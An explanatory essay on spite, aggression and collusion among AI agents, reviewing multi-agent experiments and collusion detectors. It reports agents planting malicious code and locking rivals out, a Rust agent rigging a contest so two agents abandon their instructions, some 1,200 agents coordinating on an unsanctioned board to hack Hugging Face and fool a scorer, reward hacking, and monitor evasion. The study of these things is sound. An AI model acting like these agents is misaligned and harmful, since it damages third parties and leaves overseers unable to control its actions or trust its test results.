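No agent received a reward for harming another, but each agent's success undid the work of the other two. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the machine and planted malicious code.

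This is instrumental aggression, as in the Gathering game, but the agents use ordinary administrative powers instead of a beam. An attack takes little effort because one command can remove a rival from a computer, and a successful attacker gets the whole project. An agent that mistakes a conflicting instruction for hostility also has an apparent reason to defend itself.

The models differed much more in how the conflict ended. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out by force or the conflict was never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. In many of these truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

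Some episodes with Mythos 5 and another advanced model, Mythos Preview, ended in a truce only after one agent had won by force and then restored the others' access. Anthropic points out that more capable models can also take forceful action sooner. A count of final outcomes would miss the harm done before the truce, much as a count of final scores would miss an attack from which the victim recovered.

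In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a contest over which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks. Unlike the learners in the Gifting game, these agents devised their own agreement and kept it without outside enforcement, but keeping it meant abandoning two of the three instructions they had received.

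### Fifteen days with forbidden weapons

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, describes five simulated towns with ten agents each. Agents could work, talk, vote on proposals and form relationships. They also had tools for punching, stealing and arson, although the rules prohibited all three. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of the four models.

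Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a post about the same study, gives the number of successful crimes in one run of each town:

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 46 crimes a day. The Gemini town's total was almost four times the Grok town's because it lasted longer; the Grok agents were all dead after about four days. The beam-use rate in Gathering also corrected for differences in duration.

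Deaths don't measure aggression here either. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes, and all survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none, but they failed to do what they needed to stay alive, and all died within a week.

The most discussed result came from the mixed town, where Claude agents stole from and intimidated others, though they had committed no crimes when living only with each other. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn harmful norms from their neighbours, but says it makes no causal claims about the models. The Claude agents might also have been retaliating, or stealing because others had taken what they needed. To separate these explanations, the researchers could compare the mixed town with one that was equally short of resources but had no thieves.

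Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached a natural limit or that the agents may have developed some restraint. But according to the company's post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, so there may have been too few agents left to commit or suffer many crimes.

The study has other limits. Emergence AI built the towns, wrote the rules, chose the measures and ran the tests. It ran each town several times and reports the same overall pattern each time, but the published figures come from one run that it considered representative. The ten agents in a town constantly influence one another, so each run is closer to one observation than to ten. The crime total also combines theft, which can benefit the thief, with punches and arson, so it doesn't show how much of the harm was instrumental.

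### Who counts as the victim?

The word "collusion" covers different behavior in these experiments. Zeng and Rudzicz adopt a definition in which the agents in an alliance gain and the agents outside it lose. This fits Liar's Bar, but if every seller in a market joins a cartel, no seller is left outside to lose, so the cartel counts as collusion only if the buyers are also agents in the game.

Huang and colleagues use a definition of price collusion that has the opposite gap. It requires the agents' combined payoff to rise above the competitive level, as it does in a cartel. Two allies in the Gifting game can't raise the total payoff, so this definition would not count them as colluding, even though they shut out the third player.

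A case from July 2026 fits neither definition well. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that there were about 1,200 agents and that they were trying to make a test's scorer accept cheating.

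The cheating could have worked without any agent in the group losing anything. The victims were Hugging Face, which was not a player in any game, and OpenAI, whose test the agents were trying to defeat. A definition that counts only the agents' losses would therefore exclude the harm. The broader definition used here, joint benefit at the expense of a third party, includes it if an outside company can be the third party.

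But the broader definition may also include too much. Any team that wins a contest benefits at its opponents' expense, and few people would call ordinary teamwork collusion. A narrower definition could count only coordination among agents that were supposed to act independently, or coordination that the people responsible for them had not permitted. That would still include the sellers and the OpenAI agents but exclude the teammates in Dota 2.

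The contest between the three Claude agents remains hard to judge because whether their agreement harmed anyone depends on the baseline, as in the cases of the thief and the lottery winner. Two of the agents abandoned their instructions under an agreement that no human had approved, so whoever wanted the program in Go or TypeScript didn't get it. But that person may still have been better off than with four hours of mutual sabotage.

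## Can training on harm give an agent a lasting wish to harm?

An agent that earns reward from others' losses can learn to cause them, but this doesn't show that it would harm anyone outside its training game. The behaviour might carry over to new games where harm brings no benefit, but even then the agent could be acting out of habit, like someone who has moved house but still drives toward the old one. It would be spiteful only if it valued harm for its own sake.

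Macé and colleagues argued in 2023 that spite deserves particular attention. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some kinds of training favour agents that want others to do badly.
2. This preference can become one of the agent's own goals, which may differ from its training reward.
3. Agents tend to preserve their goals, so spite could outlast other traits, even if developers fail to give the agent the goals they intended.
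4. A spiteful agent finds conflict less costly and victory more rewarding, so it is more likely to fight than to settle. It may also cause suffering because it values suffering.

They offer this as a reason for research, and say they are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in an agent whose goals have already gone wrong.

### Four routes to spite

Spite can be a useful commitment device. As we saw in Chicken, a player whose harm weight makes it refuse to yield can earn more points once a self-interested opponent learns to give way. Training on points alone could therefore favour a spiteful agent.

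But this works only if the opponent knows about the agent's preference. Macé and colleagues cite a result from evolutionary game theory that selection doesn't favour such preferences when others can't observe them. The pecking orders described earlier fit this result, since dominance weakened when agents often saw a false identity. Self-play can also remove the advantage, because both players have the same preference and neither yields.

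Harming others can also be a direct proxy for success. Suppose a designer keeps whichever of two agents scores higher. An agent losing 10–12 can give up 1 point to reduce its rival's score by 4 and win 9–8. A harm term ties harm to success even more closely, because it makes the rival's loss part of the reward.

An agent that learns from people may infer spite from their behavior. People sometimes retaliate when they gain nothing by it, and negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict. However, language models may describe people as less malicious than people describe themselves. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how people and several models rated the motives in a scenario, and concluded that the models understate malice and overstate virtue. This is only indirect evidence about the models' own conduct, since a model can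 describe malice without acting on it, or act on it without describing it.

Finally, spite can result from faulty generalisation. If the threat of a harsh punishment keeps two agents cooperating, neither carries it out during training, so they never learn that it is too harsh. Macé and colleagues suggest that human vengeance may have a similar origin. Revenge can deter, but in experiments people match it to the offence more than to its deterrent effect, and they take revenge on partners they won't meet again.

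### Other agents or red squares?

A spiteful goal has to refer to what someone else wants. Suppose an agent trains in a grid game with a reward term for harming its rival, which always appears as a red square. Firing at red squares earns as much as trying to make the rival worse off, so the reward doesn't favor learning the spiteful policy. Firing at red squares is also simpler, since the agent only needs to detect red.

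A table of Q-values, like the ones the price-setting sellers use, doesn't represent anyone's welfare. An agent that relies on such a table can do a lot of damage without having any concept of a victim.

More varied training would make a broader concept of harm useful. If rivals came in many colours and could lose points in many ways, an agent that tracked how they were doing would earn more reward than one that looked for red. Designers can also supply the concept, as they did for the game character that calculates its opponent's empowerment. Language models probably have it already, because they learn from much writing about what hurts people. But an agent that has the concept may still not want to harm anyone.

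Macé and colleagues accept that this step could fail. They say they might give up the project if they found that networks never learn goals about others' preferences, even after extensive training in mixed-motive games.

### Would the goal last?

Whether a spiteful goal lasts may depend on how goals form. In one of two possibilities that Macé and colleagues consider, the order of training matters. An agent picks up rough motives early on, such as harming others in certain circumstances, and these develop into a goal. By then the agent understands its training well enough to behave as required while keeping that goal. An early harm term could therefore have an effect that later training doesn't remove.

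In the other, the order doesn't matter, because the agent's goal depends only on what the training rewards and on the kinds of solutions networks tend to find. A harm term would then have no lasting effect if the designer removed it early, but it could become the agent's goal if it stayed in the reward.

The agents described so far show little sign of protecting early habits. The organisers of the Neural MMO contest turned "reckless" agents into "cowards" by adding penalties. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to win games in which some players belong to a secret team. At the start of reinforcement learning, the secret players copied an opponent's words almost exactly in 2% of their speeches. The share rose to 45% by step 120 of training and fell to 3% by step 240.

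Copying is a tactic rather than a goal, and probably none of these agents understood its training well enough to protect a goal. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence about more capable agents, though it shows that early aggression isn't always permanent.

Developers can also make a trait last without the agent doing anything to preserve it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavioural targets developers set for today's language models will strongly influence future ones. But this applies to any target, so it is no reason to expect spite to outlast other traits.

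### How to test for spite

Suppose an agent has learned to fire at its rivals. Designers could stop its learning and change the game in four ways to find out why it fires:

| Change to the game | Habit of firing at red squares | Harm as a means to another goal | Harm valued for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make harm costly | Keeps firing | Stops when the cost exceeds the benefit | Pays up to a limit |
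| Remove its benefit | Keeps firing | Stops | Keeps firing |
| Hide it from the victim | Keeps firing | Stops if the aim was to deter | Keeps firing |
| Change the victim's appearance | Stops | Keeps firing | Keeps firing |

No single change identifies spite. But of the three agents, only the one that values harm should keep firing both when firing brings no benefit and when the victim looks different. (The agent must be able to notice these changes, or an instrumental attacker might keep firing by mistake.)

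Researchers have run versions of some of these tests, mostly on language models and mostly to study cooperation or punishment. None of the versions below used agents trained with a constant harm weight.

**Harm that also hurts the agent.** Psychologists distinguish spite from ordinary aggression because spite also hurts the spiteful person, according to Washington State University's *Spite raised to a new scale*. *Outraged AI* (2025) varied how much language models had to give up to harm another player. In its game, a player called the dictator divides 30 points with a receiver. The model can then reduce the dictator's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of its own 10 points, from 0 to 9. The study concludes that emotion influences the models' decisions more than the number of points they lose.

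This looks like a concern for fairness, but a constant harm weight could produce part of the pattern. With λ = 0.3, an agent would pay up to 4.5 points to punish a dictator who kept 15, and up to 9 to punish one who kept all 30. It would pay more to punish the greedier dictator only because that dictator has more to lose.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping the amount of damage fixed. After a partner has failed to share, a model can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. An agent with a harm weight above 0.2 would do this whatever the partner had done, so offering the same choice after the partner had shared would help distinguish spite from revenge.

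A test for spite could also borrow from *The Pain Axis* (2026), which tests whether language models will give up something valuable to end a state that the researchers think might be something like pain. The researchers make the alternatives to a relief button more and more valuable, and compare real relief with a sham version. In a test for spite, one button would harm a rival and another would only appear to. If an agent knew the difference and gave up just as much to press either button, it would not be doing so for the sake of the harm.

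The earlier experiment in which envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples comes closest to removing the benefit of harm. But envy was part of the agents' training reward, so destroying the apples still increased that reward. To test for a lasting preference, the researchers would have to remove the envy term and see whether the agents kept destroying apples.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested whether models playing repeated games still cooperate in the final round, when it can bring no future benefit. The newest Google models cooperated until nobody could punish them, then always defected, which suggests that their cooperation was instrumental. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round. A similar test for spite would check whether an agent still does harm in the final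 round.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) measures instrumental harm as the probability that a model prefers a harmful way of protecting its goal over refusing. Researchers could test whether the model still prefers the same harmful act when it no longer protects the goal. If it did, the preference would need another explanation.

Some misconduct appears to serve another goal. Li (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied language-model agents trading on behalf of different clients. A classifier labelled 12.6% of their emails misaligned, and this misalignment tracked shortages and trading partners' behaviour. An agent that wanted harm for its own sake would have less reason to wait for a shortage, although shortages might also create more opportunities for harm.

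If victims can't know that anyone has harmed them, the harm can't deter them or build a reputation. *Measuring the distribution of spitefulness* studied people under this condition and found that most either avoided spite altogether or did as much harm as they could. A constant harm weight predicts the same split, because if every unit of harm requires the same sacrifice, either all of it is worth inflicting or none of it is. None of the experiments on learning agents described so far hid harm from its victims to test for spite.

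*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) changed the names of the moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated almost every time, even with different payoffs. When they were called Circle and Square, all four models tested stopped cooperating consistently. The models had been responding to the names of the moves as well as to the game, much as an agent might respond to a red square.

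A test for harm should change the victim instead. After training on red rivals, an agent could meet blue rivals that lose points when hit and red rocks that lose nothing. If it fired only at the rocks, it would have learned to target a colour. If it fired only at the blue rivals, it would have learned something about victims, and the test that removes the benefit could show whether it also valued their losses.

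An agent might pass all these tests and still be dangerous elsewhere. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that common remedies can hide bad behaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts.

### What competitive training carries over

Training on zero-sum games is similar to training with λ = 1. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The two players received opposite rewards at the end of every game, so they could not both gain, even in the negotiation game.

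After training on zero-sum games, one model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and some ways of reasoning carried over from the games to mathematics. By late training, the model calculated expected values in 78% of games and 28% of mathematical solutions. Zero-sum training can therefore affect behaviour far outside the games. But the study measured reasoning and success in other games, not whether models became less cooperative or more willing to harm. It leaves cooperative games to future work.

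He and colleagues rewarded their model only for winning or losing, with no separate reward for deceiving or harming anyone. Even so, the share of speeches in which secret players accused people they knew to be innocent rose from 22% before reinforcement learning to 34% after 180 steps and 40% after 240. Such an accusation harms its target, but it also helps the secret team win.

The researchers also tested the model outside the games, in conversations where it had a reason to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of conversations after 240 steps, while partial lies, such as evasions, rose from 27% to 45%. The total hardly changed, so the model had become more evasive but not clearly more dishonest.

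After 180 steps, the secret players' win rate had risen from 52% to 74% against the model they trained against, but it stayed at 37.5% against an unfamiliar one. The training may therefore have taught them tactics for one opponent more than a general skill at deception.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the effects of competition by training two language models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social-media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Rates of misrepresentation, disinformation and similar behaviour rose in nine out of ten cases. Some relative increases were large but started from a low base. The largest was in one model's social-media posts, where disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts contained less disinformation after training.

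These models were rewarded only for winning the audience's preference, not for doing any further harm to a rival, and most of the harm they did was to the audience. El and Zou also measured misconduct in the same kinds of task they used for training. Their results show that competition can make dishonesty useful, but not that it makes a model want to harm competitors or behave badly in other kinds of task.

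*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) assesses language models' traits before and after three-player social dilemmas, and argues that misalignment can spread through interaction alone, without any training. Since the models' parameters don't change, the effect may not outlast the conversation. A similar before-and-after assessment would be useful for agents that are trained on harm.

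The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Macé and colleagues did their work, has tested the central question directly. In its review of 2025, it said it had investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games leads to spitefulness. The players' rewards in these games always add up to the same total, so their interests conflict as in a zero-sum game. The Center had also studied how the way a model represents its goal early in training affects later generalisation. It had not published the results at that time.

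### When narrow bad conduct spreads

Researchers have also trained language models on one narrow kind of bad conduct and tested whether it leads to other kinds, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The examples were harmless, but the models learned to exploit new tasks and in some cases became misaligned more broadly.

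However, these models learned by imitating examples, whereas an agent with a harm term learns from reward. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* used reward to train two large models on programming tasks that they could cheat on. Cheating spread to tasks with a different structure, but the models did not become egregiously misaligned. This suggests that a learned exploit can spread without making a model generally malicious. But cheating on a programming task has no obvious victim, so rewarding harm might have different effects.

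How far bad conduct spreads may depend on how similar a new situation is to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close a model's internal representation of each test question was to that of its harmful training data. The further away the question was, the less harmful the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. They also found no general "misalignment direction" that carried over from one model to another. If harm terms work in the same way, an agent trained in one combat game would be most likely to attack in games it represents similarly, and much less likely to do so in a negotiation.

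To isolate the effect of a harm term, any such experiment would also have to compare agents trained with the term to agents that had the same amount of training without it. Untrained agents would be a poor comparison because reinforcement learning can change behavior even when nobody sets out to reward harm. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The trained models exploited flaws in unfamiliar tests 32% to 170% more often.

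### Would a less spiteful agent be easier to exploit?

If an agent did come to value harm, its bargaining would change. Suppose two agents must divide 10 units. If they fight, they destroy 4, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 6. Fighting is worth 3 units on average to each, so a self-interested agent accepts any share of at least 3. An agent with harm weight λ accepts a share x only if

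x − λ(10 − x) ≥ 3 − 3λ

which means that x must be at least (3 + 7λ)/(1 + λ).

| Harm weight of both agents | Smallest share each accepts | Shares that avoid a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 to 7 |
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 4.33 to 5.67 |
| 1 | 5 | Only 5 |

Fighting destroys the same 4 units in every row, but spite makes the loss matter less to each agent. If both know each other's limits, they can still agree. The danger arises when an agent doesn't know the other's limit. A demand for 6 units leaves the other agent 4, which a self-interested agent would accept but one with λ = 0.5 would reject. Macé and colleagues add that spite could make well-intentioned AIs less likely to join forces against dangerous ones.

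But spite also has an advantage in the same calculation. A self-interested rival that makes a final offer must give at least 4.33 units to an agent with λ = 0.5, but only 3 to a self-interested one. The main objection to reducing spite is therefore that removing it from an AI that shared human values might leave that AI with worse deals.

Macé and colleagues reply that rivals probably won't react much. A rival may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may have already committed to a bargaining policy. In either case the rival's offer stays the same, and removing spite only makes the AI more likely to accept it. They also expect reducing spite to matter most when developers have failed to give the AI human values, in which case a worse deal for the AI would not be a loss for people. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

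The reply is strongest when rivals can't observe an agent's preferences, which is also when spite is least useful as a commitment device. If rivals could infer those preferences from the agent's code or past behaviour, training would be more likely to favour spite, and the agent would lose more if its spite were removed. The other three routes to spite don't depend on whether rivals can observe preferences, so an agent could become spiteful in training without gaining any bargaining advantage from it later.

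An agent also doesn't need spite to resist exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) aims for agents that cooperate until they see evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. In the bargaining example, a self-interested agent could commit to refusing any share below 4.33. If rivals believed this commitment, the agent would get the same offers as the spiteful agent, but it would have no reason to harm them after the bargaining.

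## Should agents be built to harm each other, and how can the risk be limited?

Designers have to decide now whether to use a harm term, although it is still unclear whether one can give an agent a lasting wish to harm. Agents that attack, collude or punish have legitimate uses, and some of these uses have no harmless substitute. Designers can limit the risk by changing how they score agents, what they reward, how they monitor behaviour and how far an attack can reach.

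### Reasons for building them

The most familiar use of hostile agents is in games. Players of combat games want opponents that fight back, and Guckelsberger and colleagues built their hostile character for such games. The players have agreed to the contest and lose only points.

A second use is to find weaknesses. The robot runner studied by Gleave and colleagues looked fairly competent against normal blockers, but its flaw became obvious only when the researchers trained an adversary to beat it. Macé and colleagues similarly propose that developers search for inputs that provoke conflict and then penalise spiteful responses.

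Researchers also need colluding agents to test methods of catching them. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling built colluding poker players for *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (2013) because they knew of no suitable records of human play with known colluders. The pairs gained about 0.05 of a big blind (the first player's compulsory bet) per hand over an ordinary strategy, which human players consider enough for long-term profit.

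Agents that can punish may deter others from taking advantage of them. Hughes and colleagues used fines against agents that harmed the group, as did Tang and colleagues. Even Macé and colleagues, who want AIs to be less spiteful, want agents to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour.

### Reasons against

A method for building colluding poker players could also help somebody cheat at online poker. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) warn of a related risk, that AI models may read published safety research, including theirs, and get better at evading monitors.

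The risk of military reuse is harder to judge. Loukides advises against giving AIs guns, but a policy that fires a beam on a grid can't operate a real weapon. The harm term is a single subtraction, so keeping it out of games research would hardly hinder an army that wanted to use it. Reuse is a more serious worry with language-model agents, because the same model can play a game and operate a computer. The Claude agents that planted malicious code against one another used ordinary administrative powers, which also work outside an experiment.

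Macé and colleagues make the most developed case against treating harm as a normal objective. They argue that training in which agents do best by harming others may select for spite, and they propose training with fewer zero-sum games. A simpler danger, which doesn't depend on agents becoming spiteful, is that a designer might copy the reward subtraction from OpenAI Five into a game where both sides could gain.

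These objections apply more strongly to some uses than others. A game character that can act only inside its game poses little risk of carrying its aggression elsewhere, but a general-purpose model trained to hurt rivals could apply what it learned to later tasks.

### Harm that nobody designed

Refusing to reward harm would not prevent all of it. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes five ways in which agents can fail because their models of one another are incomplete:

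| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents' combined actions push a system somewhere at least one of them did not anticipate | Two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend effort competing for grants that they could have spent on research |
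| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model | A trader makes trades that lure others into buying or selling |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | Somebody floods a rating system with false reviews |
| Goal co-option | An opponent alters the victim's reward, data or output | An attacker changes the labels a system learns from |

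Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen without a hostile agent, so removing harm terms from the reward would not stop them. In the other three cases, the opponent may harm others only to increase its own reward, as in instrumental aggression.

Goal co-option also affects the choice of reward. A designer might give an agent a positive weight on others' welfare, but an attacker who could edit that weight could reward the agent for harm just by reversing the sign. Manheim warns that small changes to a reward function may have no obvious effect until after deployment.

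Manheim's list leaves out agents that coordinate to manipulate a system. A 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report on multi-agent risks, by Hammond and colleagues, treats such collusion as a key type of failure. It calls for different safeguards, because each colluding agent's actions may look harmless on their own.

### Tournaments that reward spite

A competition's scoring can reward entrants for harming each other even when the game's own rewards do not. Caspar Oesterheld explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that if organisers rank entrants by total score, an entrant can move up the ranking by lowering the score of somebody above it.

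Suppose that four programs each play all the others. During its match with A, program B can give up 1 point to take 10 from A:

| Program | Score if B does not attack | Score if B attacks A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 |
| B | 95 | 94 |
| C | 80 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 60 |

The attack lowers B's score but moves it into first place. If the organisers paid entrants in proportion to their points, B would have no reason to attack. Oesterheld considers this scheme the most principled but impractical. It would pay people merely for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might bring the tournament under gambling regulations. Much of the reward is also prestige, which organisers can't distribute in proportion to points.

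He proposes instead to split the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only programs from the other group, and the organisers rank it only against programs in its own group. A and B never meet if they are in the same group, and if they are in different groups, B can still attack A, but B loses a point and gains nothing in the ranking. Some conferences face a similar problem when authors review papers that compete with their own, and they can solve it by assigning those papers to other reviewers.

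The split makes the results less precise. With 40 entrants, each program faces 20 opponents (Oesterheld says 19) instead of 39, so the uncertainty due to the choice of opponents rises by about 40%. Outsiders could also restore the incentive by running the published programs in an ordinary tournament or by comparing scores across groups. Organisers could publish only the rankings, but readers would not know whether the second-placed program was nearly as good as the first.

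Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself. It also shrinks as the number of entrants grows, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. A tournament with two entrants is zero-sum. A large tournament can be almost as hostile if only two programs have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other.

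The same reasoning applies to training, where Macé and colleagues recommend selecting agents by absolute rather than relative performance. A developer who needed a ranking could limit the comparison to agents that had not played each other. But neither change removes a conflict that is part of the game. In the 2022 Neural MMO contest, for example, a team gained by outlasting the others in its match, no matter how the organisers compared the totals.

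### Changing the reward

A designer who wants limited hostility can cap the harm bonus. If only the first 10 tags in Adversarial Pursuit earned a reward, a predator that had trapped a prey would gain 8 from those tags and lose 0.2 on every later attempt. It would then do best to stop, but the prey would still be tagged 10 times.

Removing the bonus eliminates the direct reward for harm, but agents may still attack for gain, as agents without such a reward did in DeepMind's Gathering game. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where a safety method depends on such a game, as in debate, where AIs argue against each other before a judge. They acknowledge that developers would need evidence that these changes don't make their systems much less competitive.

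A positive weight on the other agent's reward can prevent these attacks too. It works like a harm weight with the sign reversed, so in the earlier example where the thief keeps all the loot, any weight above 0.25 makes stealing a net loss for the thief. Sharing rewards can also help the whole group, as it did in the rebuilt harvest game.

However, the weight has to cover everyone the agents might harm. Mazrooei and colleagues created their colluders by adding 0.9 times a partner's winnings to each player's own. Three-player poker is zero-sum, so the partner's winnings u_j equal −u_i − u_k, where k is the third player. Each colluder therefore maximised

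u_i + 0.9·u_j = 0.1·u_i − 0.9·u_k

Dividing by 0.1 doesn't change the best strategy, so each colluder played as if it had a harm weight of 9 on the third player, even though the designers had added only concern for a partner. Sellers that value each other's profits but not their buyers' welfare have a similar effect on buyers. In the earlier market example, such sellers charged the monopoly price.

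### Charging agents for the losses they cause

The mechanism described by Ng and colleagues charges each agent for what its presence costs the others. It uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which generalises the second-price auction. Every agent reports how much each possible joint action is worth to it, and the mechanism carries out the joint action a* with the highest total. Agent i then pays

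p_i = max_a Σ v_j(a) − Σ v_j(a*)

where v_j is the value agent j reports and both sums leave out agent i. The first term is the best total the others could have had, and the second is the total they get.

Suppose three agents share a field and A can remove B:

| Joint action | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| A removes B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

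The mechanism chooses the attack because it has the higher total. B and C get 4 between them instead of the 8 they could have had, so A pays the difference of 4 and keeps 6. B pays nothing because the attack is also the best action for A and C combined, and C pays nothing because it is also the best for A and B combined. The mechanism therefore charges A for the harm without forbidding it, and the money goes to the mechanism rather than to B.

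If removing B were worth only 7 to A, the total would be 11 and nobody would attack. A could claim a value of 10 to make the attack go ahead, but it would still pay 4. That would leave it with 3, less than the 4 it gets from peace, so it does better by telling the truth.

In this second case, though, B has to pay to be left alone. A and C could have had 11 between them if A had removed B, but they get 7, so the formula charges B 4. Ng and colleagues find the same oddity in a sale, where a seller must pay to keep its own property. One solution is to set all payments to zero when the status quo continues. If the attack is worth 10 to A, this rule charges A 4 but gives B 7 and C 1. Every agent ends up 2 points better off than under peace, but the rule pays out 4 points more than it collects, and somebody has to supply them.

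The designer needn't know the agents' valuations in advance, but the mechanism must receive a report from everyone affected and be able to enforce its choice. It would not account for harm to anyone outside the system, such as Hugging Face in the July 2026 incident.

In a single round, an agent does best by telling the truth, whatever the others report. Making honesty the best policy is harder over many rounds, because the value of an action depends on what everyone will do and pay later. Even when Ng and colleagues assume that every agent fully knows how the environment works, honesty is best only if the others are honest too. They then survey ways agents could learn approximate valuations.

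Agents' mistakes about future payments can lead a mechanism to make the wrong choice. Ng and colleagues describe two agents at the entrance to a tunnel with treasure at the end, worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If the first expects to pay 90 for the treasure, it may report a value of 10 for entering. If the second ignores the future payment and reports 90, the mechanism sends in the second agent, which values the treasure less, and charges it 10.

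Agents must also leave any harm term out of their reports. Suppose an attack lowers A's game reward by 1 and B's by 5, and both A and C count B's loss as their own gain. A then reports a change of +4, C reports +5, and B reports −5. The sum is positive, so the mechanism approves the attack even though it lowers the total game reward by 6. It also charges A nothing, because C's reported gain cancels out B's loss.

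### Finding colluders from their play

None of these payments would stop agents from secretly helping each other, so designers may also need a way to detect collusion. Mazrooei and colleagues measure how much each agent's actions raise or lower the others' expected winnings. They start with a value function, which estimates what an agent would win from a given point in the game if everyone then followed a standard strategy. After each action, they record the change in every agent's estimated winnings in a collusion table, and they average these changes over many hands.

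They give this example, in which each column shows the effects of one agent's actions (they also record the effects of the cards dealt):

| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +2 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 |

The total impact score adds up the effects of a pair's actions on the pair itself. For A and B, it is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact score compares how each member of the pair treats its partner with how it treats everyone else. A's actions helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13. B's actions helped A by 13 and hurt C by 7, a difference of 20, so the pair's score is 33. The other two pairs score −14 and −19.

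Mazrooei and colleagues tested the method on 14 poker players they created, including strong and weak colluders and some that favoured a neighbour by accident. The weak colluders lost less than other weak players, but they still lost money, so an investigator looking for suspicious profits would have missed them. The researchers report that their method worked in this artificial setting, but they don't claim that a high score proves collusion. They intend the scores to help human investigators decide whom to examine first.

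The method needs a record of every action, a good value function and agents outside the partnership for comparison. If three sellers all kept prices high and helped one another equally, their marginal impact scores would be zero. An investigator would have to add the buyers to the table to see who was losing.

In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) measure the mutual information between agents' actions, which is how much one agent's move reveals about another's. They report that this measure can detect varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extended version works in poker.

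Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players never choose the same move and choose every other combination equally often. Seeing one player's move rules out one of the other's three options, so the mutual information between their moves is log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, or about 0.58 bits. If one player always plays rock and the other always plays scissors, the mutual information is zero, even if the players are colluding, because neither move reveals anything new. It can also be high without collusion, for example when two sellers respond independently to the same change in costs.

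### Finding colluders from their internal activations

Language-model agents can hide an agreement in innocent-looking messages, so Rose and colleagues looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. Their training examples came from 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents voted between two options. In half of the runs, two agents had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote.

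The detector works in three steps:

1. A simple classifier, called a probe, learns which direction in the activations best separates colluding agents from honest ones.
2. In a new run, each agent gets a score for how far its activations point in that direction.
3. A rule combines the agents' scores into a single number for the group, and a high number raises an alarm.

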